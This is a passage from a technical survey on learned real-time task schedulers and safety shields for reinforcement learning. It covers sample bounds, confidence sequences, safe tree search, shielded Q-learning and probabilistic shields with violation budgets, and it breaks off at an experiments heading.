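A scheduler that has learned a model can compute the best policy for that model, which may not be the best for the real system. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove a limit on the difference. Let $|V|$ be the number of controller states, $\pi_{\min}$ the smallest probability and $\beta$ the loss in mean cost that the designer will tolerate. If the learned distributions are accurate to within

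$$\varepsilon\ \le\ \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\min}}{8|V|+\beta\,\pi_{\min}},$$

the policy's mean cost in the real system is within $\beta$ of the lowest possible. This holds with probability at least $1-\gamma$, the confidence in the learned distributions. (The penalties do not appear in the condition, so it makes sense only if costs are scaled to a maximum of 1.)

With 10,000 controller states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and a tolerated loss of 0.1, the limit on $\varepsilon$ is

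$$\frac{0.01}{80{,}000.01}\approx 0.000000125 .$$

Hoeffding's inequality then requires about $1.6\times10^{14}$ draws for 95% confidence on a distribution with four outcomes. Collecting them at one job every three milliseconds would take about 15,000 years.

The true requirement may be stricter still. The theorem limits $\varepsilon$, but the robustness lemma behind it limits the transition error $\eta$ and defines $\pi_{\min}$ as the smallest transition probability in the MDP, which can be a product of several small numbers. For example, six factors of 0.1 multiply to one in a million. Using that value for $\pi_{\min}$ instead of 0.1 shrinks the permitted error by a factor of 100,000 and increases the number of draws by a factor of ten billion.

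Learning was much faster in their experiment. They took a system with one hard and two soft tasks, a type that has about 10,000 states in their benchmarks, and repeatedly computed the best mean cost for the learned model, which converged quickly to the true optimum of about 0.06. They note that they stopped before the point where the guarantee holds. The curve shows the cost that the model predicts, which can be lower than the true optimum, rather than the cost of running the learned policy on the real system. The result is encouraging evidence from one small system, but it doesn't certify any particular schedule.

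Most of the gap comes from the worst case that the theorem has to cover. In some MDPs, tiny errors accumulate over thousands of states. For example, a system that moves up or down a ladder of 10,000 rungs with equal probability spends the same amount of time on every rung in the long run. If the learned model puts the chance of moving up at 0.5001, it predicts that the system will be on the top rung about 55 times as often as on the bottom one. The estimate of a cost attached to the top rung would then be badly wrong.

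The scheduling examples behave differently because new jobs keep replacing old ones. In the two-task system, every round starts afresh. With a penalty of 10, an error of 0.05 in the probability of a long soft job therefore changes the predicted mean cost by only 0.17 and does not change the choice of schedule. This suggests that a much better bound may be possible for such systems, but Busatto-Gaston and colleagues do not prove one.

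Glaubius and colleagues' bound is just as impractical. For two tasks with jobs of up to 8 ticks, a discount factor of 0.95, a tolerated error of one unit of cost and 95% confidence, it requires about $5\times10^{13}$ jobs. Their simulations used the same discount factor and longer jobs, but all the strategies they tested had low error rates in runs of only 20,000 decisions. The best strategy followed the current estimates without deliberate exploration.

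These theorems show that enough data will lead to a near-optimal schedule, but they are little help in deciding when to stop sampling. A more practical method is to compute the lowest and highest optimal cost among all the models that fit the confidence intervals, and to keep sampling until the two are close. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use Clopper-Pearson and a union bound to build such intervals for shields, with between 10 and 20,000 draws per distribution. But ordinary confidence intervals are no longer valid if the learner keeps checking whether it has enough data.

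### Stopping when the results look good

A 95% confidence interval misses the true value at most 5% of the time if the learner fixes the number of draws in advance. If the learner computes a new interval at each of ten equally spaced sample sizes, the chance that at least one misses rises to about 19% under the usual normal approximation. If the learner continues forever, the chance rises to 100%. This is because the error of a frequency after $m$ draws shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt m$, but by the law of the iterated logarithm it exceeds any fixed multiple of $1/\sqrt m$ infinitely often.

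Repeated checking is especially harmful when the data determine the stopping point. A Clopper-Pearson interval narrows as the observed frequency moves away from one half, so a lucky run can both move the estimate away from the truth and make the interval narrow enough for the learner to stop. Hoeffding's interval for a single probability doesn't have this problem, because its width depends only on the number of draws. A learner that waits for a certain Hoeffding width has in effect chosen its sample size beforehand, as Busatto-Gaston and colleagues do.

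Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found this mistake in most earlier methods that sample an MDP until the result is precise enough. These methods use the full failure probability at every check, which invalidates their proofs. In practice, Hoeffding's inequality is so conservative that Kueffner and colleagues could not find a case where the implementations based on it fail reliably.

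One remedy is to divide the failure probability among the checks. If check number $i$ receives a share of $6/(\pi^2i^2)$, the shares add up to 1 even over infinitely many checks. Dividing the probability widens the margin by an amount that depends on how often the learner checks. With four outcomes and 1,000 draws, Hoeffding's margin is 0.050 for a single check. It grows to 0.098 if the learner has checked after every draw, but only to 0.053 if the learner first checks at 1,000 draws and then each time the number of draws doubles.

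Budde and colleagues describe another valid method. The learner first uses part of the failure probability for a rough estimate, then calculates how many more draws it needs in the worst case that this estimate allows. If the rough estimate shows that an outcome is rare, far fewer draws are enough.

A confidence sequence provides an interval after every draw, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, all of these intervals contain the unknown probability. One way to build it is to imagine, for each candidate value $q$, a gambler who bets against $q$. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and receives odds that would be fair if $q$ were correct. In a fair game, the chance that the money ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. If it does, the learner can rule out $q$ permanently, and the values that remain form the interval. The guarantee holds however often the learner checks the interval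 and whenever it stops.

For the 1,000 recorded jobs, one of the betting rules that Kueffner and colleagues use gives intervals of 0.439–0.561 for one-tick jobs and 0.002–0.030 for four-tick jobs. The Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are valid only for a sample size chosen in advance, were 0.460–0.540 and 0.004–0.021. The betting rule allows checking at any time, which makes its interval for one-tick jobs about 50% wider.

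On a set of benchmark MDPs, the new methods needed about 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous valid method, which Kueffner and colleagues had reimplemented after finding an error in its code. Part of the reduction comes from using each new estimate immediately to decide where to sample next. Their sampler can visit unsafe states, which a scheduler with hard deadlines must avoid. Such a scheduler can still use the intervals, but it has to choose its samples within the safe region.

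### Dependent draws

All these bounds assume that the draws are independent. Suppose jobs arrive in batches of ten that work on the same input and take equally long. The 1,016 jobs then contain only about 102 independent draws, so the true margin is 0.158, but the formula still gives 0.05 because it uses the number of jobs as the sample size.

In a robotics example from Glaubius and colleagues, several tasks share a robot arm, so the duration of a job depends on where the previous job left the arm. They restore independence by requiring every job to return the arm to a fixed position before it finishes, which takes extra time. Alternatively, a designer could include the arm's position in the state and learn a separate distribution for each position, but each distribution then needs its own samples.

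The model multiplies the tasks' probabilities, which causes a different error when the tasks are dependent. If two tasks each have a long job 10% of the time, the model calculates that both are long 1% of the time. If heavy memory traffic always slows them together, the true figure is 10%. More data on each task separately makes each estimate more precise but doesn't correct the product, so the scheduler has to record how often long jobs coincide.

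### Changing distributions

Old data can also mislead if the distribution changes. Suppose 10% of the first 9,000 jobs are long, and then a software update raises the figure to 40% for the next 1,000. Over all 10,000 jobs the frequency is 13%, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% interval of about 11.6% to 14.4%. This narrow interval contains the average probability over the whole period, but the current probability is far outside it. Confidence sequences do not solve this, and Kueffner and colleagues leave changing probabilities to future work.

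Such a change can make the schedule more expensive, but it can't make a hard job late if all the new values were already on the lists.

The usual remedy is to estimate from only the most recent $m$ jobs. If the probability changes by at most $v$ per job, and the jobs are independent, the error of a two-outcome estimate at a given moment is, with 95% confidence, at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2m}}+\frac{vm}{2}.$$

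The first term is the sampling error and the second is the error from outdated jobs. A longer window reduces the first and increases the second. If the probability can drift by 0.01 per thousand jobs, the best window is about 2,600 jobs and the margin is about 0.04. Collecting data for longer does not reduce this margin. To choose the window, the designer has to know or assume the maximum rate of drift.

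## Choosing a policy from the learnt model

Once a scheduler has estimated the distributions, it can look for the safe schedule with the lowest mean cost. It uses the estimates only to choose between safe actions, so an error in them can raise the mean cost but can't make a hard job late.

A standard way to find the cheapest schedule is value iteration. Let $V_n(s)$ be the lowest expected cost over the next $n$ ticks from state $s$, with $V_0(s)=0$. Then

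$$V_{n+1}(s)=\min_{a\in \text{safe}(s)}\Big[c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_n(s')\Big],$$

where $\text{safe}(s)$ is the list of safe actions, $c(s,a)$ the expected cost in the next tick and $\hat P$ the estimated transition probability. As $n$ grows, $V_n/n$ approaches the lowest mean cost in the learned model. In the original two-task example, the soft job incurs its penalty of 10 with probability 0.6 every three ticks. From the starting state, $V_3$ is therefore 6 and $V_6$ is 12, which gives the mean cost of 2.

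The program must compute the safe actions from the original lists of possible values, not from the estimates. If a hard job can take three ticks but none of the first 1,000 did, that length has an estimated probability of zero, and a safety game based on the learned model would leave it out.

### When a wrong estimate changes the schedule

In the two-task example, the same two schedules are best for every value of the probability, so a wrong estimate of it changes only the predicted cost.

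With a third task, the best policy depends on the estimate. Suppose a second soft task also releases a job every 3 ticks, due 2 ticks after release. Each job needs 1 tick and incurs a penalty of 3 if late. The hard job leaves one spare tick per round for the two soft jobs. Giving it to the first soft task avoids a penalty of 10 with probability 0.4, or 4 on average. Giving it to the second always avoids a penalty of 3, so the first soft task should get the tick.

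| Estimated probability of a short job (true value 0.4) | Estimated saving from the first soft task | Task that gets the spare tick | Real mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | first | 3.00 |
| 0.35 | 3.5 | first | 3.00 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | second | 3.33 |

The schedule changes only if the estimate falls below 0.3. An error of $\varepsilon$ in the probability changes the estimated saving by $10\varepsilon$ per round, so the scheduler can choose wrongly only if the two real savings differ by at most $10\varepsilon$ per round. A wrong choice therefore loses at most $10\varepsilon/3$ per tick.

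Underestimates last longer than overestimates because a scheduler that wrongly stops running the first soft task gets no more data on how long that task's jobs take, so it never discovers the mistake. If it wrongly favors the task, each new job improves the estimate. The scheduler can avoid this by collecting enough samples beforehand or by occasionally giving the tick to the neglected task, which is just as safe.

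### Exact solution with a model checker

A probabilistic model checker is a program that computes exact properties of an MDP, such as its lowest mean cost. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues used one called Storm, as did the 2018 study that assumed known distributions.

*Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues, 2023) gives about $10^8$ states as the typical limit for tools such as Storm. The limit was lower in the scheduling experiments, where Storm found the optimum for systems with up to four tasks and about $10^5$ states but ran out of time on five soft tasks with about $10^6$ states.

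A designer who knows every safe action may still be unable to compute the best schedule, because the cost calculation must include the soft tasks, which the safety game can leave out. In the largest benchmark system, the safety game has roughly 30 million states, while the cost calculation involves about $10^{30}$.

### Tree search among safe actions

Monte Carlo tree search avoids building the whole MDP. At each tick it looks a fixed number of ticks ahead, chooses one action, and starts again at the next tick. In the benchmark systems, the number of states roughly doubles with each tick of lookahead, reaching about a billion states at a horizon of 30 ticks, so the search samples only a small fraction of them and concentrates on actions that look promising.

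The search builds a tree with the current state at its root. For each action it has tried, it stores the number of visits and the average score, where scores run from 0 to 1 and a higher score means a lower cost. Each iteration has three phases:

1. Selection. Starting at the root, the search repeatedly chooses an action and draws a random outcome from the learned distributions, until it reaches a state that is not yet in the tree. It adds this state as a new node.
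2. Simulation. From the new node, the search plays random actions up to the horizon, often many times over. The average score is the first estimate of the node's value.
3. Back-propagation. The search adds the result to the averages of all the actions on the path from the root to the new node.

A common rule for the selection phase is to choose the action $a$ that maximizes

$$\text{average}(s,a)+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}},$$

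where $N(s)$ counts the visits to the state, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the search chose $a$ there, and $C$ is a constant. The second term favors actions that the search has rarely tried. Suppose $C$ is 1 and the search has visited a state 100 times. One action has an average of 0.70 after 80 tries and another has 0.55 after 20. Their totals are 0.94 and 1.03, so the search tries the second action again. If the result is 0.76, back-propagation raises that action's average to 0.56.

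When the search has used up its budget, the scheduler runs the action with the best average for one real tick.

In its first two phases, the search compares only safe actions during selection and draws random actions only from the safe ones during simulation. Restricting the choice at the root would be enough to protect the hard deadlines, because the processor carries out only that choice. Restricting the actions deeper in the search makes the cost estimates realistic. In the two-task example, an unrestricted simulation could run a long soft job for both ticks before the deadline. If the search counts only soft penalties, starting with the soft job would then appear to incur no penalty, although the real scheduler will have to switch to the hard job after one tick.

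The horizon must be long enough to include the consequences of a choice. In the same example, the system incurs the soft penalty only when the next soft job arrives at tick 3. With a horizon of 2 ticks, no safe action appears to incur a penalty, so the search might leave the soft job waiting.

Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and Raskin (2020), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search guided by Symbolic Advice for MDPs*, prove that such a restriction preserves the usual convergence guarantee if it always leaves at least one permitted action, whatever happens by chance, and does not remove every optimal plan. As the number of iterations $n$ grows, the expected estimate at the root approaches the best value for the chosen horizon, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $(\ln n)/n$, and the probability of choosing a suboptimal action goes to zero. The simulation phase can use any restriction, because simulations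 provide only the first estimates.

The full set of safe actions meets both conditions if the goal is the best safe schedule. The earliest-deadline-first rule for hard tasks always leaves a permitted action, but it can exclude the best schedule, in which case the search converges to the best one the rule permits. The theorem doesn't show how good the choice is after a few hundred iterations.

The same paper tested the two restrictions separately on the video game Pac-Man, in which the player collects food while avoiding ghosts. On a small grid with four randomly moving ghosts, plain tree search won 17% of games and human players won 44%. Restricting only the selection phase raised the search's win rate to 25%, restricting only the simulations raised it to 71%, and restricting both raised it to 85%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the better cost estimates that restricted simulations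 give. The search still lost 15% of games because its selection phase checked safety only three steps ahead, and several ghosts can trap the player whatever it does. In the scheduling problem, the safe region rules out such traps.

### Shielded Q-learning

Q-learning needs no model of the distributions. It learns a number $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, which estimates the total future cost of taking action $a$ and then acting as well as possible. After each step, the learner moves this number closer to

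$$\text{cost}+\gamma\min_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the state that followed and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that reduces the weight of later costs. Deep Q-learning uses a neural network in place of a table, so the learner can estimate values for states it has never visited. A shield restricts both the learner's choices and the minimum over $a'$ to safe actions.

Once trained, the network can choose an action almost immediately, whereas tree search starts its calculation again at every tick. But the network has to choose good actions across the whole range of states after training on limited experience.

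### The 2021 experiments

In the 2021 version of their study, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues compared these methods on 11 synthetic task systems. The smallest had 3 tasks, and the largest had 4 hard tasks and 12 soft tasks. The tree search looked 30 ticks ahead, explored 500 nodes per decision and ran 100 random simulations for each new node. The Q-learning network had two hidden layers of 64 units and trained for 10,000 steps. Its probability of taking a random action fell from 1 to 0.02 during training.

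Both methods came in three versions. The first restricted actions to the full safe set, and the second restricted them to earliest deadline first on the hard tasks. The third allowed every action but set a very high penalty for missing hard deadlines. The table gives the mean cost over 600 steps for the eight systems with hard tasks, where H stands for hard and S for soft. A dash means Storm gave no result.

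| System | Optimum (Storm) | Tree search, full safe set | Tree search, earliest deadline first | Q-learning, full safe set | Q-learning, earliest deadline first | Tree search, penalty only | Q-learning, penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1H, 2S, fixed arrivals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| 1H, 2S | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 1H, 3S | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1.13 | hard miss |
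| 2H, 1S | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.92 | hard miss |
| 2H, 5S | – | 1.93 | 2.14 | 2.39 | 2.48 | 3.44 | hard miss |
| 3H, 6S | – | 2.88 | 2.97 | 3.42 | 3.47 | 4.17 | hard miss |
| 2H, 10S | – | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.42 | 1.6 | 0.3 | hard miss |
| 4H, 12S | – | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.68 | 2.87 | 2.1 | hard miss |

With the full safe set, tree search had a lower cost than Q-learning on seven of the eight systems. The difference was small on systems with three or four tasks and large on the biggest systems, reaching 1.2 for tree search against 2.68 for Q-learning on the largest. The three systems without hard tasks show the same pattern. With four soft tasks, tree search had a cost of 0.52 and Q-learning 0.56, and the optimum was 0.38. With ten soft tasks, tree search had a cost of 0 and Q-learning 0.96. Training the Q-learner for several million steps on the ten-task system did not produce a good schedule.

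Busatto-Gaston and colleagues attribute the difference to how the methods use information. Tree search considers many possible futures of the current state, while Q-learning learns from the single sequence of events it observes. The comparison is also uneven because tree search has a model of the system, which Q-learning lacks, and can take minutes to make each decision.

Earliest deadline first was a good substitute for the full safe set in large systems. With tree search, it raised the cost by 11%, 3%, 0% and 8% in the four largest systems. Its worst result was on a small system with two hard tasks and one soft task, where the full safe set reached the optimal cost of 0 and earliest deadline first had a cost of 0.2.

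The numbers are rough, and the table has no margins of error. With a penalty of 10 per late job, three extra late jobs in 600 steps would raise the mean cost by 0.05, more than some of the differences in the table. The optimum for the large systems is unknown, so a cost of 1.2 could be close to it or far above it. The study doesn't include a simple scheduler that runs hard jobs by earliest deadline and then soft jobs in the same way, which would have been a useful comparison. The large gap between tree search and Q-learning on the large systems is probably real, since it appears in all of them, but the evidence comes from one research group and artificial tasks.

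### Penalties and prohibitions

Q-learning missed hard deadlines in six of the eight systems when it was penalized for misses instead of being barred from unsafe actions. The study reports that long training and very high penalties do not fix this. Tree search with a penalty missed no hard deadlines in 600 steps, but this is weak evidence of safety. If the steps were independent, a scheduler with a 0.5% chance of a miss at each step would still complete 600 steps without a miss about 5% of the time.

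The earlier example with a three-tick deadline shows why it is difficult to choose a penalty. Letting the soft job go first saves its penalty of 10, but the hard job then misses its deadline if it needs 3 ticks. If this happens with probability $q$ and a missed hard deadline costs $M$, the unsafe choice has the lower expected cost whenever

$$qM<10 .$$

$M$ must exceed 10,000 if $q$ is one in a thousand, and 10 billion if $q$ is one in a billion. A designer who doesn't know $q$ can't tell whether a penalty is high enough, but the prohibition works for every $q$.

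Even a large enough penalty has no effect on a Q-learner if no miss occurs during training. In this example, 10,000 training steps contain about 3,333 rounds. If one hard job in a million needs 3 ticks, the chance that training includes such a job is about 0.3%. The learner will therefore almost certainly learn no penalty for the unsafe choice, whatever the value of $M$.

High penalties can also make it harder to choose between safe actions. Tree search with a penalty had a higher cost than tree search with the full safe set on all eight systems, for example 2.1 against 1.2 on the largest. Noise is a likely reason. If a missed hard deadline carries a penalty of 10,000 and occurs in 2% of the random simulations, the average of 100 simulations has a standard error of about 140, which hides differences of a few units between soft penalties. A prohibition removes this noise because no simulation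 includes a missed hard deadline.

### Minutes of computation for one tick

Each tree search decision took 1 to 4 minutes on a standard laptop. If a tick lasts a millisecond, 60,000 to 240,000 ticks pass during each decision. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues expect optimized code and parallel hardware to speed up the search substantially, but closing a gap this large probably also requires a different method or an application with much longer ticks.

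One option is to run the search in advance and train a neural network to imitate it. Chakraborty and colleagues tried this on Pac-Man. Plain tree search took 9 seconds per move and won 55% of games. A restricted search did better, winning 87%. A network trained on the restricted search's decisions needed almost no computing time per move but won only 64%.

They also trained a network to replace the safety check. The exact check at the root added 8 seconds per move, while the network took 3 milliseconds. Pac-Man stayed safe in 90% of games with the exact check at the root, but in only 71% with the network there. The network was more useful for pruning the whole tree, which the exact check was too slow to do, and the restricted search reached 87% this way.

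A scheduler with hard deadlines could combine the two approaches by having a network propose the next action and an exact rule reject it if it is unsafe. The exact rule needs much less computation here than in Pac-Man, because earliest deadline first only has to find the waiting hard job with the nearest deadline. Errors in the network would then affect only the soft penalties.

### Learned schedulers from 2025 and 2026

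Some recent schedulers are fast enough for real-time use but rely on penalties alone. *TempoNet* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Q-learning scheduler that makes each decision in less than a millisecond. The scheduler uses a small transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to compare all waiting jobs at once. In one comparison it met 87% of deadlines on average, with results ranging from 7% to 100%. In a separate test with three tasks that overloaded the processor, it met 79%, far more than classical rules such as earliest deadline first.

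TempoNet offers no hard guarantee. It earns one point for each completed job and loses one for each missed deadline, regardless of which task the job belongs to. If it can complete either one hard job or two soft jobs, completing the hard job scores 1 − 2 = −1 and completing the soft jobs scores 2 − 1 = +1, so the reward favors missing the hard deadline. When a processor is overloaded, someone has to decide which jobs may be late, and a single hit rate for all jobs doesn't account for that decision.

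*Agile Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Task Scheduling in Edge Computing* (Avan, Azim and Mahmoud, 2025) deals only with soft deadlines. Its scheduler assigns video-analysis tasks from cameras to nearby servers, and learning counts as complete when more than 98% of the cameras have all their deadlines met for 100 training episodes in a row. To speed up learning, the method blocks some actions, such as assigning a task that already has a server. Unlike a shield, it still allows assignments that would miss a deadline and only gives them a negative reward.

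A mathematical guarantee about learning may not cover deadlines either. In *No Regret Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Online Scheduling with Multi-Stage Tasks*, Xu, Guo and colleagues study a model without deadlines, in which the scheduler doesn't know how often each type of task arrives. They prove that the scheduler's long-run ratio of reward to cost approaches the best possible. The gap shrinks with the fourth root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes 16 times as many tasks.

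Two schedulers from 2026 do give hard guarantees, both by applying a fixed rule outside the learned part. One, the controller in *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning*, moves each proposed allocation of a wireless link to the nearest safe one. As long as a safe allocation exists in every slot, the controller's total loss relative to a benchmark policy also grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of slots.

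The other is the accelerator scheduler that checks each plan against a worst-case schedule. Without the check, the learned policy in *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* missed a few hard deadlines, even though its training had penalized each miss about 270 times as heavily as late work with soft deadlines. The network computes a plan in at most about 38 microseconds, less than 1% of the 5 milliseconds between decisions.

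## When safety depends on probabilities that must be learnt

Some systems have no policy that is safe against every possible outcome. Suppose two hard tasks each release a job every 3 ticks, due 2 ticks after release. Jobs of the first task always need 1 tick, and jobs of the second usually need 1 tick but occasionally 2. When a long job arrives, the processor has 2 ticks to do 3 ticks of work, so every schedule makes one of the jobs late. The safety game then deletes the starting state and leaves no safe actions.

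If the designer can't relax a deadline or remove a task, the only option is to replace "never" with "with probability at most $p$". This is weaker than a hard constraint because it allows some runs to break the rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) proposed such limits for this reason, and gives the example of an autonomous taxi whose probability of a collision must stay below 0.5%.

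Such a limit becomes stricter as the run gets longer. To keep the chance of a late job below 1% for 1,000 rounds, or three seconds with millisecond ticks, the probability of a long job must be at most about one in 100,000. For a one-hour run, it must be at most one in 120 million. Supporting the first limit with a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval requires about 367,000 jobs with no long ones. Supporting the second requires about 440 million, which is two weeks of continuous testing.

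### Two different chances of failure

Unlike under a hard constraint, the estimates also determine which actions are safe, so a wrong model can make the policy unsafe. Even if the model is right, a run can violate the constraint by bad luck. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) bounds these two risks separately. With probability at least $1-\zeta$, its method returns a policy that violates the constraint in at most a fraction $p$ of runs.

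Before anyone collects the data, the overall chance that a given run will violate the constraint is therefore at most

$$(1-\zeta)\,p+\zeta .$$

With a limit of 1% and 95% confidence in the model, the total risk is 5.95%. Tightening the limit to 0.1% reduces it only to 5.1%, because most of the risk comes from uncertainty about the model. Keeping the original limit but raising the confidence to 99.9% reduces it to 1.1%.

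A wrong model affects every run that relies on it, unlike bad luck, which occurs separately in each run. If a manufacturer installs the same learned shield in 1,000 machines and the model is wrong, all 1,000 may exceed the limit, and running them for longer won't average out the error.

### Violation budgets

Checking the risk of each action separately isn't enough. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a three-stage run. In each of the first two stages, the controller can choose a risk-free action or a risky one that causes a violation with probability 0.1. The third stage causes a violation with probability 0.1 whatever the controller does. Suppose the probability of a violation over the whole run must not exceed 0.2.

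Taking one risk gives a total violation probability of $1-0.9^2=0.19$, which is within the limit, but taking both gives $1-0.9^3=0.271$. A shield that counts only future risk would permit both. At the first stage, it permits the risk because the controller could be careful afterwards, for a total of 0.19. At the second stage, the remaining risk is again 0.19, because the calculation leaves out the risk already taken.

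Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by adding a violation budget to the state. The budget is the probability of a violation that the controller may still incur from that point on, and it starts at $p$. With each action $a$, the learner also chooses a budget $v(s')$ for every state $s'$ that might follow. The shield accepts the choice if

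$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\le y\qquad\text{and}\qquad v(s')\ge u(s')\ \text{ for every } s',$$

where $y$ is the current budget and $u(s')$ is the lowest violation probability that any policy can achieve from $s'$.

In the example, the budget $y$ starts at 0.2. A violation has already happened in a bad state, so that state's budget must be 1. If the controller takes the first risk, the budget $v$ for the second stage must satisfy $0.1+0.9v\le0.2$, so it is at most 0.111. The second risk requires a budget of 0.19, so the shield blocks it. If the controller avoids the first risk, it has the full 0.2 at the second stage and may take the second risk.

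The rule keeps the probability of reaching a bad state within the limit $p$ because the budget starts at $p$, never rises in expectation, and equals 1 in every bad state.

A fixed list of permitted actions is less flexible than a budget. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (2025) computes lists that permit as many actions as possible while still meeting the specification. In the three-stage example, a fixed list can permit the risk at the first stage or at the second, but not at both, whereas a budget lets the learner choose between them.

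### Which probabilistic shields keep their limit

Many published shields do not guarantee a limit on risk over the whole run. The δ-shield introduced by Jansen and colleagues compares each action's risk with that of the safest available action, and blocks the action if the ratio is too high. This rule always leaves at least one action, but it doesn't use $p$. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every risky one. If all the available actions carry some risk, small increases can add up over a run to far more than the designer intended.

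Heck and colleagues tested several shields on models whose probabilities they knew exactly. One was an additive δ-shield, which permits a fixed increase in risk instead of a fixed ratio. The table shows results for agents that pursue reward and ignore safety. Each cell gives the violation probability, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

| Model and limit | No shield | Additive δ-shield | Classical shield | New online shield |
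|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 1% | 47.9% | 47.9% (about 100%) | 0% (77%) | 1.0% (79%) |
| Drone delivery, 20% | 24.0% | 24.0% (about 100%) | 0% (21%) | 16.0% (54%) |
| Slippery corridor, 10% | 12.5% | 0% (2%) | 0% (2%) | 10.0% (20%) |

The additive δ-shield either had no effect or was as strict as the classical shield, which permits only the safest actions. The online shield starts out as strict as the classical one. After each episode, it allows choices it had previously blocked, as long as the worst policy it would then permit still stays within the limit.

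It must not make these additions during an episode. Suppose a fair coin sends the controller to room A or room B. Each room has one safe action and one that is certain to cause a violation, and the probability of a violation must not exceed 0.5. A policy that takes the unsafe action in only one room is acceptable. If the shield can update immediately, it permits the unsafe action in A when the coin lands on A, since the total probability of a violation is only 0.5, and likewise for B. A policy that takes the unsafe action in both rooms then causes a violation every time.

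Heck and colleagues use the same example to prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are systems in which no shield can both enforce the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. To do both, a shield in room A would need information about what the policy would have done in room B. Violation budgets avoid this problem by requiring the learner to specify, before the coin lands, how it divides its budget between the rooms. A learner that assigns 1 to room A and 0 to room B is allowed to act unsafely in A but not in B.

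### Ranges instead of exact probabilities

If the probabilities come from data, a shield can replace each one with a confidence interval computed from the counts. The result is an interval MDP, which represents every MDP whose probabilities lie within these intervals.

Suppose a controller in a single state can stop safely or take an action that sometimes causes a violation. The action caused a violation in 13 of 70 earlier attempts, so the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for its violation probability is about 10% to 30%. If the limit is 20%, a shield that uses the observed rate of about 19% would allow the action, but one that uses the upper end of the interval would block it.

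| Shield | Number compared with the 20% limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic (also called robust) | 30% | block |
| Point estimate | 18.6% | allow |
| Optimistic | 10% | allow |

More data would settle the matter. With 150 violations in 1,000 attempts, the interval is about 13% to 17%, and all three shields allow the action. With 250 in 1,000, it is about 22% to 28%, and all three block it. (Heck and colleagues also call some of their shields optimistic and pessimistic, but they mean assumptions about what a policy would do in situations that did not occur, such as the other room.)

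A pessimistic shield with a violation budget can still allow the action in some runs. If the controller randomly takes the action with probability at most $\tfrac23$, the worst-case violation probability is at most $\tfrac23\times0.3=0.2$, which is the limit.

#### Robust value iteration

When a run has many steps, the shield needs the worst-case violation probability from every state. Robust value iteration starts with 1 for the bad states and 0 for all others, and then repeatedly computes

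$$u_{k+1}(s)=\min_a\ \max_{P\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}P(s')\,u_k(s')$$

for every state that is not bad. Here $\mathcal P(s,a)$ contains all the distributions that fit within the ranges. The maximum finds the worst of these distributions, and the minimum finds the action that limits the damage.

The worst distribution is easy to find. The program first gives every outcome its lowest permitted probability, and then assigns the rest to the most dangerous outcomes until each reaches its upper limit. For example, suppose an action can lead to three states:

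| Next state | Violation probability from there | Range | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 1 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Damaged | 0.2 | 0.10–0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Normal | 0 | 0.70–0.90 | 0.70 | 0.89 |

The worst-case violation probability is $0.05+0.25\times0.2=0.10$, and the best case is 0.03. The worst case doesn't use the full 0.30 for the damaged state, because the three probabilities have to add up to 1.

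Value iteration approaches the answer from below, so a program that stops too early underestimates the danger. A sound shield needs values that are guaranteed to be at least as high as the true ones. The program can check its candidate values by applying the formula to them once more. If no value rises, they are safe to use.

### Robust Shielding

In June 2026, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combined violation budgets with interval MDPs in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their only change to the budget rule is that the expected next budget must not exceed the current one for any distribution in the ranges.

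The soundness theorem states that if the ranges contain the true probabilities, every policy allowed by the shield stays within the limit in the real system, including the unfinished policies that a learner tries during training. This guarantee holds with the same confidence as the ranges, which was 95% in the experiments.

A second theorem limits how much reward the shield can cost. Suppose the total reward of a run always lies between $-B$ and $B$. Leaving aside the numerical error in $u$, and under some technical conditions, the best shielded policy earns at most

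$$2B\,\frac{\eta H}{\kappa+\eta H}$$

less than the best safe policy for the real system. Here $\eta$ is the largest error that the ranges allow in any transition distribution, measured as half the sum of the differences. $H$ bounds the expected number of steps until a run has either violated the constraint or become permanently safe. The slack $\kappa$ is the gap between the limit and the lowest worst-case violation probability that any policy achieves.

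With $B=1$, $H=20$ and $\kappa=0.1$, an error of 0.001 allows a loss of up to 0.33, and an error of 0.0001 allows up to 0.04. The loss therefore vanishes as the ranges narrow. But $H$ is often unknown, and the paper's general bound on it grows exponentially with the number of states, so the theorem is more useful for proving convergence than for predicting the loss in a particular system.

#### The experiments

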